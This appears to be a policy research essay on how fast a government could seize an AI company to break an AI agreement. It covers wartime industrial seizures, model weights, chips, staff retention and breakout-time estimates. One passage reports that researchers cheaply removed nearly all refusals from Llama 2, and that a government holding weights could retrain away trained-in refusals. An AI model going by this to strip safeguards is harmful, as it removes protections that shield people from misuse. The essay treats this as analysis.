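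Presidents made many of these seizures without clear legal authority. Before June 1943, nearly all seizure orders in labour disputes cited only the Constitution, the laws in general and the president's position as commander in chief. Congress then passed the War Labor Disputes Act, which allowed seizures but required the government to return a plant within 60 days of restoring its productive efficiency. By then the practice was two years old, and the Supreme Court did not rule on its constitutional basis until the steel case.

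The coal mines show how little a seizure could change. In May 1943 the US Interior Department seized the mines to end a national strike. Mine managers became agents of the government, and the mines flew the American flag, but the same miners dug the coal. They went on strike again twice in June and once in the autumn. The government kept the mines producing partly by conceding much of what the miners wanted, and the union eventually won better pay through an agreement with the interior secretary. Soft-coal output for the year was slightly higher than in 1942.

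Montgomery Ward fought hardest against seizure, although it was mainly a retailer. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, objected to the labour board's terms for a union contract. The National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front* recounts how two soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office in April 1944 as he shouted "To hell with the government!"

Avery had made the government's case easier to argue. His company handled two-fifths of the country's mail-order business, had repeatedly advertised itself as essential to the war effort, and had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce supplies, according to Lawfare. A federal appeals court upheld the second seizure in 1945. If an AI developer calls its work vital to national security in order to get electricity or chips, the government might use that claim against it.

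In the eight seizures outside labour disputes, the government was trying to make a company perform better, and it usually replaced or overruled the managers. Late deliveries or poor management were the most common reasons. The Navy supervised a Remington Rand plant that was making unacceptable parts for bombsights, and it put another shipbuilder in charge of a Los Angeles shipyard with excessive costs. At the Triumph Explosives company, which had apparently bribed procurement officers, the government installed new directors, and prosecutors indicted former officials.

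Replacing a company's managers did not always work. The government seized the aircraft maker Brewster in April 1942, replaced its board and returned the company a month later. Brewster kept delivering fighters late, and the Navy ended its contract in 1944.

One of the eight came close to creating something new. In November 1941 the federal government took over the Grand River Dam in Oklahoma, a state power project that had missed its completion date and defaulted on loan interest. A federal administrator replaced the managers and finished the work. But the dam was already under construction, so the government was completing a known design that it had financed itself.

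### Britain and Canada

Britain mobilised its arms industry in 1915 mainly by regulating private companies and building new factories. The Ministry of Munitions, which David Lloyd George set up after a shortage of artillery shells, could declare a private works a "controlled establishment". The owner kept the works, but the ministry limited its profits and restricted strikes. The ministry also built more than 200 National Factories and had private firms or local boards of businessmen manage many of them. Annual shell output rose from about half a million in 1914 to tens of millions by 1917.

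In the Second World War, the British government again paid private firms a fee to run factories whose buildings and machines it owned. It called these agency factories, and there were 265 of them by March 1945, according to *Government and Industry*, a chapter of the British official history of war production. The Air Ministry complained in 1940 that the fee gave managers too little reason to be economical, but the committee that considered the complaint could not find an agency factory with higher costs or lower efficiency than the average commercial one.

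State-run and agency factories together employed rather less than a quarter of the workers in war industry. The rest worked for private companies, over which ministries had considerable informal control. The Ministry of Aircraft Production kept resident technical officers in more than 50 firms, and its research establishments helped the firms' designers. It also had the power to appoint administrators to failing companies, which it used several times. Papers Past's *British Aircraft Industry* reports that it appointed a new managing director at the aircraft company Fairey in December 1942. The ministry set aside a company's board and took over its ownership only once, at Short Brothers in March 1943.

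Short Brothers built the Stirling bomber and the Sunderland flying boat. Its designs were good, but it had grown from a small workshop into a huge manufacturer and could not produce efficiently. According to Hansard's *Short Brothers*, Lord Geddes told the House of Lords that the firm had at one point needed about 120,000 hours of work per aircraft, while another firm needed 40,000 for a comparable one. By then the government had put nearly three times the company's own capital into it.

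Before taking over the firm, ministers lent it staff and ordered an inquiry. The board appointed an experienced outside chairman but then overruled his proposals. The minister, Stafford Cripps, appointed a controller, who reported that he could not succeed without full control of the company. Cripps then took all the shares so that he could appoint the directors. When a member of parliament asked why he had not requisitioned the company for a rent instead, Cripps replied that requisition covered only a company's physical assets, not its business (Hansard, 1943).

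The Short Brothers group delivered 69% more aircraft in the year after the change of management than in the year before, with fewer workers on average. Cripps gave these figures to the Commons (Hansard, 1944). He had an obvious interest in showing success, and he was comparing the new management with an unusually bad year. Even so, the increase is too large to dismiss, and it is the best evidence that a seizure can do more than maintain output. The firm already had its designs, factories and orders, and lacked only competent management. Cripps did not draw a general lesson from it. When a member asked a week later whether he would take over the rest of the aircraft industry, he answered "No, Sir" (Hansard, 1944).

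The jet-engine company Power Jets is a closer parallel to an AI laboratory, because most of its value lay in its engineers. Frank Whittle, an air force officer, had developed Britain's first jet engine there. In 1944 the government took over the company to set up a permanent state research centre for gas turbines, according to a written answer by Cripps in Hansard (1944). The owners accepted about £135,000 after the ministry refused arbitration, according to *Power Jets a brief resumé*.

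Several private firms were already developing a jet engine under government contract, so Cripps was not trying to obtain one, as he told another member in April (Hansard (1944)). One of those firms, Rolls-Royce, supplied the engines for Britain's first operational jet fighter that summer. According to Papers Past's *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry*, the state company could do research and solve problems for others but could not make a finished engine, however good its engineers' ideas.

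Whittle resigned in January 1946. By April, 16 of the specialist engineers had also left (Hansard (1946)), and four more engineers and four draughtsmen soon followed (Papers Past, *More Resignations*). Private industry quickly hired the key members, according to Grace's Guide. They had stayed for nearly two years after the takeover, through the end of the war. They left once they had other choices in peacetime and the government had suggested that this was a good time to go for anyone who did not want to be a civil servant.

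Canada took over Eldorado because the Allies needed its uranium for the atomic bomb. The company had rare experience in processing uranium ore, and owned a mine at Great Bear Lake in the far north and a refinery at Port Hope, Ontario. It reopened the mine in 1942 to fill American orders. That year C. D. Howe, the Canadian munitions minister, asked Eldorado's president, Gilbert LaBine, to buy up shares secretly for the government. In January 1944 Howe announced that the government was expropriating the remaining shares at $1.35 each, and kept LaBine as president.

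The takeover gave the government control over who received the uranium and who knew about it, but the supply had already begun under ordinary contracts. The government had been acquiring the company for a year and a half without the public or most shareholders knowing.

### How the United States got the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project is the clearest wartime case of a government obtaining something that no company had made before. The US Army ran the project but hired private companies and universities to do most of the work. Union Carbide and Kodak's subsidiary Tennessee Eastman operated uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

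The chemical company DuPont reluctantly took on plutonium production. When General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, approached the company in late 1942, its executives doubted that the process would work, and they remembered Senate hearings in the 1930s that had portrayed DuPont as a war profiteer. Groves told them that the president considered the project supremely important. DuPont agreed to do the work at cost plus a fee of one dollar, gave up any claim to patents and insisted that the government cover its liabilities.

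DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state. The first large reactor there started up in September 1944, and Hanford delivered its first plutonium to Los Alamos in February 1945, a little over two years after the company agreed to join the Manhattan Project.

DuPont's judgement proved as useful as its labour. The physicists had calculated that the reactor needed about 1,500 channels for its uranium fuel, but DuPont's engineers added about 500 more as a precaution. Hours after the reactor first ran at significant power, it began to shut down because the reaction was producing a form of xenon gas that absorbs neutrons. The engineers solved the problem by loading fuel into the extra channels. The reactor would have failed if DuPont had followed its instructions and built only what the physicists specified.

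The Manhattan Project relied heavily on compulsion to obtain land and ordinary goods, but the Army made agreements with the organisations whose skill it needed. The government took the land at Oak Ridge and Hanford by compulsory purchase and forced the residents to leave. It used the highest priority ratings to obtain materials ahead of other military programmes. It also paid for and owned the plants.

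Congress created a state monopoly on nuclear production only after the bomb existed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred ownership of all fissile material in the country to a new Atomic Energy Commission, with compensation for any private owner. It reserved nearly all production plants for the Commission, ended patents on making fissile material or atomic weapons, and imposed severe penalties for revealing nuclear secrets. The monopoly displaced few owners because the government had paid for almost everything it covered.

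Throughout the US government's monopoly on owning reactors and nuclear fuel, contractors did much of the work and supplied much of the expertise. General Electric replaced DuPont at Hanford in 1946, and in 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission hired DuPont again to build more reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence from 1954 and to own the fuel from 1964.

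### Does the claim hold?

The first half of the claim holds well for the United States. About six in seven of its Second World War seizures arose from labour disputes, and in most of these the government wanted the same product from the same people. Truman's 1952 order also left the steel companies' presidents in charge of their mills. But where a company was slow, dishonest or badly run, the government tended to replace its managers, as it did at Brewster and Triumph.

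The second half is correct about the atomic bomb but needs more qualification elsewhere. British state factories developed many new weapons themselves. According to *Government and Industry*, the Royal Ordnance Factories made the first versions of most field and anti-tank guns, solved the early production problems and sent experienced staff to start new plants. At their peak, the 43 factories employed more than 300,000 workers.

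Willing contractors could also struggle with a product that was new to them. The British government gave most of its tank orders to car and locomotive companies, expecting their experience to carry over. But the companies had "everything to learn about tank production", and there were long delays in the early years of the war. In 1944 the Ministry of Supply converted a state gun factory to build the new Centurion tank.

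There is also a dispute about how willing American contractors were and how much of the achievement was theirs. UNC Charlotte's *Historian’s Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II* (2017) summarises *Destructive Creation*, in which the historian Mark Wilson found antagonism as well as cooperation in business records. Many executives resented wartime regulation, and industry ran a campaign that promoted its contribution and dismissed the public sector's. Wilson attributes the familiar story of private enterprise winning the war partly to that campaign.

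*The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* describes how the US government paid for new defence plants, equipment and tools, and then had companies run them. Companies also knew that a 1940 law let the president seize a plant if its owner refused a government order. Both the money and the threat of seizure may have made them willing to cooperate.

We can't tell from the record whether contracts work better than seizures. Governments seized companies that were on strike or failing and gave contracts to companies they thought capable, so the contractors would probably have done better anyway. Nobody tried to seize DuPont and force it to produce plutonium, for example. But wartime governments had broad powers to seize companies and almost never used them to get something new. Officials who badly needed results evidently thought agreement worked better, and the Hanford reactor suggests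 why.

### What carries over to AI companies

Seizing an AI company would be most useful for keeping an existing service running, as at British Steel, and the company's engineers could carry on much as the coal miners did. Building a forbidden frontier model would be more like producing plutonium at Hanford, because its makers would have to solve problems that the government could not specify in an order.

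Taking over premises for a willing contractor to use transfers especially well to AI. A data centre can switch from one customer's work to another's far more easily than a carpet factory could switch to making cartridges, which required new machines. A government might also pool several companies' chips, as McAdoo pooled the railways, although clusters in different places are harder to combine than railway lines.

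Wartime governments had advantages over industry that governments today lack over AI companies. They were often a factory's only customer and had paid for much of what was inside it. When Roosevelt seized North American Aviation's aircraft factory in June 1941, he could point out that the government already owned the machinery, the materials and the unfinished aircraft. AI companies have mostly bought their chips with private money and sell to millions of customers. A state monopoly on AI like the one the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created for nuclear material would therefore require the government to take much more private property, and pay much more compensation, than the original did. It would also be harder to enforce, because people can copy model weights but not plutonium.

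Britain had experts in its own ordnance factories and aircraft research establishments who could tell when a company was performing badly and help put it right. A renouncing state that has closed its frontier AI programme would also have fewer people who can do either, unless it keeps a standing team of the kind that Ward-Jackson and McBride propose.

The war itself also helped. *Government and Industry* attributes much of British managers' effort to duty and national service, which made up for weak financial incentives. AI researchers might feel the same if their country were under attack, but they would have less reason to if their government were breaking an agreement because it feared falling behind. Whittle's engineers stayed through the war and left in peacetime, and a crisis over an AI agreement might fall anywhere between war and peace.

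The wartime cases probably overstate how long a state would take to make use of private companies' AI capability. DuPont spent most of its two years at Hanford building the site from nothing, whereas AI companies' data centres already exist. The months of inquiries and failed compromises at Short Brothers may be a better guide to the delay a seizure would add.

Treaty partners would also find a contract harder to detect than a seizure. When the government seized Avery's mail-order company, newspapers across the United States printed photographs of soldiers carrying him out of his office. DuPont's work on the atomic bomb at Hanford stayed secret until the bombing of Hiroshima, and a partner that watched only for takeovers would have missed it. Eldorado's shareholders did not know that their company's president was buying for the government.

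## What would a government gain by seizing an AI company, and how soon?

The British government got little from nationalizing Power Jets once its engineers had left, but the nationalized coal mines kept producing because the same miners kept working in them. An AI company partly resembles both, because its most valuable files take minutes to copy and anyone competent can run its machines, but it also depends on a few hundred people who can resign.

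### Weights, code and data

Of an AI company's assets, model weights are the easiest to transfer. Even a very large model fits on a handful of disks, so a government with access to unencrypted weights could copy them within a day. To run the model, it would also need the company's serving software and enough suitable chips.

Model weights lose value mainly as they age. Drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier laboratory, jhallard expects in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a seized model would fall behind its closed competitors within three months, and that within a year it might be behind what capable hobbyists run on their own machines. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, also say that frontier models stay useful for months before newer ones replace them.

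Both accounts assume that companies are still racing each other. If an agreement stopped frontier development, no newer models would appear, at least openly. A company's last model from before the agreement, or one just under the permitted limit, might then stay close to the best in the world for years. An agreement would therefore raise the value of existing models, which are the asset a government can seize most easily.

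A seized model may also refuse government requests. In jhallard's scenario, a fictional continuation of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials get access to the newest model without the contested contract terms, but it still refuses military requests because the company trained the refusals into its weights. This would be a smaller obstacle for a government that held the weights and could retrain them. In 2023, researchers removed nearly all the refusals from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing. Frontier developers may have made their models harder to alter since then, but a government could spend far more.

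Training code is as easy to copy as weights but harder to use elsewhere, because engineers write it for a particular cluster and model design. jhallard points out that a rival laboratory knows at once how to use extra chips but may struggle to fit another company's improvements into its own system.

The records of past experiments could be worth more than the code. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took only 9.6% of its research computing budget in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the rest went to finding out what worked, producing synthetic training data and building unreleased models. A government with good records could skip much of that work.

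But researchers don't write down everything they know. jhallard describes experiments that succeed for reasons no one can explain, and decisions made on instinct under extreme time pressure. Grok 4 suggests how much such knowledge matters. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller competitors. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improved methods that the other companies kept to themselves.

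A government can copy stored data too, although it may not have the right to use material the company licensed from others. But copying doesn't secure the new data that customers generate by using the product. If a seizure drives customers away, the company loses one of its main sources of training material for the next model.

### Chips and suppliers

A government could easily hold a computing cluster but would find it hard to move. jhallard thinks a government could transfer existing computing capacity to another laboratory within weeks, provided the laboratory could operate it, while new chip orders take months or years.

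Seizing an AI developer is often the wrong way to get chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the AI laboratories of Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. That leaves more than half outside the leading developers, much of it with cloud companies that a government could approach directly.

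A government can also control developers by controlling chips. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the United States might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody outside a government project could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their owners but could no longer compete. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

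The government would also have to keep paying the suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends close to $40 billion a year, more than the Pentagon's latest request for all its Defense Production Act activities. Investors and customers now pay these bills. A seizure would deter investors, and if the government switched the cluster from serving customers to training, it would also lose most of the revenue.

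Some suppliers provide AI itself. jhallard cites reports that xAI's staff wrote software with Anthropic's Claude until Anthropic cut them off. A company whose engineers depend on a competitor's coding model would work more slowly as soon as it lost access, and a foreign competitor would have good reason to cut off a government that had just broken an agreement.

### Staff who can leave

The best-known evidence of how AI researchers might react to a change of control comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors reversed the decision and resigned (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). Noam Brown, a researcher who signed the letter, warned that there would be "no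 OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The board reinstated Altman within days.

The letter shows that a workforce can organise quickly and that a legally valid decision may be impossible to carry out. It is weaker evidence that staff would leave after a seizure. The threat worked, so nobody knows how many would have acted on it. Microsoft had also offered the staff jobs, with the computing power to continue the same research. A government that controlled the other domestic AI companies could block such offers at home but not abroad.

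jhallard expects a seizure to go wrong more quietly. Employees stop working late, communicate more formally and spend more time covering themselves on paper. A retraining job takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four people on whom important systems depend leave within a month, probably beginning with safety researchers who object to the government's demands. The company reorganises around each gap, which takes up the attention of its leaders and slows teams that had nothing to do with the government's project.

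These people are unusually hard to keep. jhallard writes that many of the most important are already rich and care more about the work and its purpose than about another million dollars. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so they are free to join a rival. A government could not easily hire a replacement team either. Meta hired leading researchers with packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but when jhallard was writing in early 2026, it had still not caught up with the leading American laboratories.

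Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens. jhallard notes that the government could use this by speeding up visas for staff at cooperative companies and delaying them for others. But someone who loses a visa takes their knowledge to another country. Governments can restrict travel in the name of national security, and in 2025 news outlets reported that some employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had surrendered their passports. Democracies find it easier to restrict what people do abroad than to stop them from leaving. Since October 2022, the United States has required its citizens to get a licence before helping with certain advanced chip production in China. A similar rule could keep a researcher from working for a foreign rival, but it wouldn't make them work for the government.

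### Forcing people to work

Britain controlled labour more tightly than most democracies in the Second World War. Under the Essential Work Order of March 1941, the minister of labour, Ernest Bevin, could designate a workplace as essential. Its workers then needed a government official's permission to quit, and its managers needed the same permission to dismiss anyone, except for serious misconduct. In return, the employer had to guarantee a minimum weekly wage and provide decent conditions. Workers who were persistently absent or late could be prosecuted. The order covered millions of people.

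The order addressed a serious problem in a labour shortage by keeping experienced workers from moving to better-paid jobs. It suited factories because supervisors could see whether someone was at the bench. But an official would find it hard to tell whether an AI researcher was obstructing the work or making an honest effort and getting failed experiments.

Even in coal mining, compulsion failed when enough people resisted. Miners at Betteshanger colliery in Kent struck in January 1942, although a wartime order had made strikes illegal. A court jailed three union officials and fined about a thousand men. The strike continued, the government released the officials after 11 days, and hardly any of the miners paid their fines. A state that needed several hundred AI researchers would be in an even weaker position, because it could not replace those it jailed.

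The United States could not copy Bevin's order without a constitutional challenge. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Supreme Court used it to overturn the conviction of a Florida worker who had taken an advance on his wages and not done the work. The Court described the freedom to change employers as a worker's main defence against bad pay and conditions. Three months earlier, President Roosevelt had asked Congress for a national service law covering civilians, but Congress never passed one.

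Military conscription is the main exception, because the Supreme Court has held since 1918 that it is not involuntary servitude. Congress passed a law for drafting doctors in 1950 and could in principle pass a similar one for AI engineers. However, the power to draft anyone lapsed in 1973, so a president would need a new Act of Congress to draft AI researchers.

European law gives governments more room to compel work. The European Convention on Human Rights bans forced labour but exempts military service and work required in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community. Germany's constitution lets the government assign people liable for military service to civilian jobs during a state of defence. France's requisition power would be quicker to use than either. As with the French refinery workers, such powers would work better on a data centre's technicians than on its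 researchers.

### AI that does the staff's work

The staff's bargaining power may be shrinking, because AI now does much of what they used to do. Fortune (2026) reported in February that AI wrote 70–90% of Anthropic's code, and that OpenAI called its model GPT-5.3-Codex "instrumental in creating itself". According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its systems in May 2026. A typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

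Writing code is only part of building a model. In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

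Anthropic also tested its models on 129 moments when its researchers had chosen poorly, having each model propose a next step. The best model in April 2026 proposed a better step than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked only moments when the human choice was poor, the result does not show that the model has better judgement than its researchers. The company still considers people better at judging which problems matter and which results to trust.

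An outside test is also evidence that a government could not replace all the staff with AI models. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch's work is research and analysis rather than training frontier models, but it requires some of the same judgement.

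An AI's most useful skill for a government may be finding faults in an unfamiliar system. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation, and it found the single setting responsible in about two hours, instead of the usual two or three days. A team that had just taken over a data centre would face problems like this constantly. If it had also obtained the company's weights, it would have an assistant already able to work on the company's code.

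jhallard accepts that this could undermine the whole argument about staff. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one in which 15 executives direct mostly automated research would look more like a defence contractor, and governments know how to deal with those. Jhallard considers it perhaps the most likely long-term outcome that the government simply waits until the companies need fewer people. The last 50 researchers might also keep their influence indefinitely, and jhallard does not claim to know which will happen.

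### Would the state manage?

Schneier and Sanders are much more confident about public ownership. They want the United States to take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies fail in the financial markets. The government would then run their research like the national laboratories and their computing like a public utility. Staff would move to civil-service pay, and those who objected could leave for any private laboratory that could still afford to hire them. Schneier and Sanders cite America's long record of public research in spaceflight and nuclear power, and the public AI laboratories that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run.

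Much of this disagreement comes from the different circumstances each side has in mind. jhallard imagines a government coercing one thriving company while its competitors are hiring. Schneier and Sanders imagine a crash, after which employees would have fewer rival offers and the government would be rescuing their jobs. They also want useful, affordable AI and reject the race for more capable systems, so they can accept losing some of the most expensive researchers. A state that broke an agreement in order to catch up with a rival could not accept that loss.

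jhallard's account comes from direct experience of how these companies work, but the chain of resignations and lost customers in it is a thought experiment. No government has seized a frontier laboratory. The national laboratories show that talented people will work for the state, as they did at Los Alamos, but most of them chose to join. For a hostile takeover in something short of war, jhallard's pessimism about new research seems better founded. It applies much less to running a model that already exists.

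### Estimating breakout time

The breakout time of a state that relies on a company has four parts:

breakout time = legal order + physical control + reorganisation + training

The legal order might take a day under an existing law or a week under a new one. To take physical control, the state must reach the machines and secure the passwords and keys. Reorganisation includes replacing people who leave, learning the company's systems and getting a large computing job to run reliably. If the state only wants to use an existing model, it needs no time for training.

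The length of a training run depends on its size and the speed of the cluster. Engineers measure the size in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the run makes use of 40% of that capacity:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations:

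5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

The speed assumed here is close to that of Nvidia's H100. The 40% is somewhat generous, since Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the main stage of training on a related chip, the H800, and less for the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error.

Grok 4 was released in July 2025, so its size is no longer a good guide to the frontier. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ operations by December 2026. Developers rarely publish their figures, and informal estimates for the biggest models of 2026 are lower, around 1.3 × 10²⁷.

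| Size of run, in operations | Mistral's 13,800 chips, if each equals five H100s | 100,000 chips | Largest known data centre, equal to 1.5 million H100s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 210 days | 145 days | 10 days |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ (informal estimate for 2026) | 545 days | 376 days | 25 days |
| 5 × 10²⁷ (trend to December 2026) | 5.7 years | 4 years | 96 days |

A cluster of 100,000 chips was enough to train a frontier model in 2025. On the higher estimate it no longer is, because the training run would take four years and a larger cluster would be ready sooner. SpaceX could still train a frontier model in about three months at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre.

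### Three starting points

What a government gains by seizing a company depends on what the company already has. The illustrative figures below assume that the government can act within a week, secures the site in three days and, if it has to train a model from scratch, wants one the size of Grok 4.

| What the state starts with | Legal order and physical control | Reorganisation | Training | Total |
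| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company with near-frontier weights | 10 days | 7 days | None | 17 days |
| A company that adapts open models | 10 days | 30 days | 60 days | 100 days |
| A bare data centre with 100,000 chips | 10 days | 180 days | 145 days | 335 days |

If the state seized near-frontier weights, it could be using the model in days or weeks, even if many of the researchers left, because serving a model takes far fewer people than improving it. If it instead wanted a new model of Grok 4's size, and the company had 100,000 chips, the total time including training would be 162 days with a cooperative staff. If everyone left, the state would be close to the position of having seized only a data centre, which on these assumptions would take 335 days, nearly six months longer.

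A company that adapts open models, like the one Ward-Jackson and McBride propose, would give the state a working team and a reasonable result in about three months. But the result would depend on the best model others had released. Schneier and Sanders estimate that open and Chinese models are only a few months behind those of the leading laboratories. If an agreement also stopped the release of such models, the company would have no newer ones to adapt, and building a better one would require a full training run.

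A state that seizes a bare data centre gains nothing until it has found people, software and data. The 180-day estimate for this is the least certain number in the table. A state with an experienced public laboratory might need two months, while one without that experience could fail altogether. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so a leading country could lose its whole advantage during a takeover that long if its rival kept working.

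### Building a cluster from nothing

A state without a suitable data centre would have to build one first. Epoch AI estimates that developers can rent a small number of chips almost immediately but wait about half a year for purchases of up to $1 billion. A project costing around $3 billion, roughly the price of 100,000 advanced chips, requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years to build. If construction took 18 months and the state assembled its team meanwhile, a training run the size of Grok 4's would finish after about 690 days. Seizing a bare data centre would shorten that by almost a year.

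Larger sites take longer. Epoch AI currently puts the build time for a gigawatt-scale data centre at 2.1 years, counted from the first visible land clearing to the point when the site's total power reaches one gigawatt. Individual projects range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt (2026). Epoch AI usually allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for installing the racks and connecting the network. A gigawatt would power about 920,000 H100s at the ratio of chips to power in OpenAI's fleet, enough to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations in roughly 160 days. Building the site and training the model would therefore take about two and a half years.

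A government in a hurry could use an existing building. xAI was told that its first Colossus data centre would take 24 months, but equipped it in 122 days inside a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, as a slide deck by the investment firm BOND notes. That is probably close to the fastest possible time, and is achievable only if the chips are available. A state under an export ban might wait much longer for chips than for the building.

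Getting electricity often takes even longer. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, gives 18–24 months for building the shell in most American markets and an average national wait of four years for power. The construction-software company Archdesk, citing research by the property firm JLL, gives waits of about eight years in London and ten in Amsterdam for a new 50-megawatt site, which would run only about 46,000 H100s. A determined state would face shorter waits, because in an emergency it could move its own project to the front of the queue or take power from other users, but these figures still show how valuable an existing connection is.

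### Which assumption matters most

The bare data centre takes 335 days in the example. Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Change | New total |
| --- | --- |
| The legal order takes 60 days instead of 7 | 388 days |
| Reorganisation takes 60 days instead of 180 | 215 days |
| The run uses 15% of the chips' capacity instead of 40% | 576 days |
| The cluster equals 1.5 million H100s | 200 days |
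| The run is ten times larger | 1,637 days |
| The state must repeat a developer's experiments | 830 to 1,700 days |
| The state already has near-frontier weights | 17 days |

The range for repeating experiments uses Denain and Wu's highest and lowest shares for final runs, and assumes that spending on computing is proportional to time on the cluster. It is probably too high, because a state could learn a good deal from published research and other companies' models. Denain and Wu found signs at MiniMax, but not at Z.ai, that followers need fewer experiments, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

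The law makes surprisingly little difference to how long a government would have to wait. Even a two-month court battle adds less time than a modest drop in how efficiently the chips run. Having good model weights saves the most time, because the government can then skip training and most of the reorganisation. If a state has to train its own model, the wait depends mainly on the size of the training run relative to the cluster and on how much of the experimental work it must repeat.

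France's position could therefore change greatly within a few years without any change in its laws. A training run at the higher estimate of today's frontier would take nearly six years on the chips that Mistral bought in March 2026. It would take a little over five months on the gigawatt of capacity that Mistral has sold in advance, if the company manages to build it.

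## How have earlier arms agreements treated private industry?

A company acting for purely commercial reasons can shorten its government's breakout time, as Mistral's planned data centre could for France. Arms negotiators have faced the same problem with shipyards, aircraft factories and chemical plants since the First World War. They have tried four approaches: ignoring private industry, restricting its preparations for war, inspecting it, and prohibiting the dangerous activity altogether.

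### The dispute over war potential

The Covenant of the League of Nations, the treaty that founded the League in 1919, committed members to reduce their armaments and described private arms manufacture as open to "grave objections". In May 1926 a Preparatory Commission met in Geneva to prepare for a disarmament conference, but its members soon disagreed about what to count as armaments.

France wanted a treaty to take account of "war potential", meaning everything a country could draw on in a long war. Its policy came from a national defence council dominated by soldiers and technical experts. *The French Approach to Disarmament Between 1920-1930* (Chirouf, 1988) quotes the council's definition, which covered a country's people, materials, money, geography and even the education of its youth. The council accepted that no treaty could limit most of these, but it made an exception for the aircraft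 and chemical industries because a state could quickly turn them to making weapons. It wanted to stop any one country from monopolising these industries, and suggested an international watchdog.

The council was thinking of Germany. The Treaty of Versailles had disarmed Germany in 1919, but French planners noted in 1925 that it still had more people than France and considerably larger steel and chemical industries. If both countries had few visible arms, Germany would be stronger.

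According to the UK Parliament record of a June 1926 debate, Lord Cecil, the British delegate, agreed that a country's strength in war ultimately depends on its population and resources, but he thought no agreement could reduce those. A treaty could reduce the forces ready to cross a frontier at once, and he thought security depended on those forces. He called the argument about potential one of the most fruitless anyone could engage in, because it would require examining all of a country's resources, including its morale.

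The Commission mostly agreed with Cecil. It found that limiting a country's ultimate war strength was not practicable "at the present time", but that a treaty could limit forces that a state kept permanently or could use without mobilising. The French then argued that a state's war potential should at least affect how many arms it could have, because a surprise attack may overwhelm a weak country before it can mobilise, while a strong one can recover. Cecil dismissed this as "semi-metaphysical" and expected governments to look mainly at their neighbours' arms.

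The Commission's military committee could not agree on what an armament was. Some delegations submitted lists that included pigs, fogs, birth rates and ocean currents, according to TIME's *The League of Nations Weasel Words*. The committee moved these into a separate definition of "potentials of war", and the American delegate complained that his colleagues were treating ordinary resources as armaments. In October the New Zealand Herald's *Disarmament Report* (1926) carried a cable from Paris saying that the Commission's report endorsed the French view, over British and American objections.

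France in effect asked the League to take Germany's factories into account but overlook France's own reservists. It could mobilise about five million men with military training, and it insisted that a treaty leave them out. Its delegate, Joseph Paul-Boncour, argued that the reserves left over from the war would dwindle within 15 to 17 years, that nobody could supervise them, and that a limit on weapons would restrain them anyway. Chirouf finds this unconvincing, since conscription would keep producing trained men. Britain dropped its objection in 1928 in return for a French concession on warships.

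Although self-interested, the French council had found a useful test, which was how long a civilian industry would take to convert to arms production. If a state needs two years to turn a tractor works into a tank factory, its neighbours have time to respond, and a treaty can reasonably leave the tractor works unrestricted. The council worried about aircraft and chemicals because neighbours might have much less warning.

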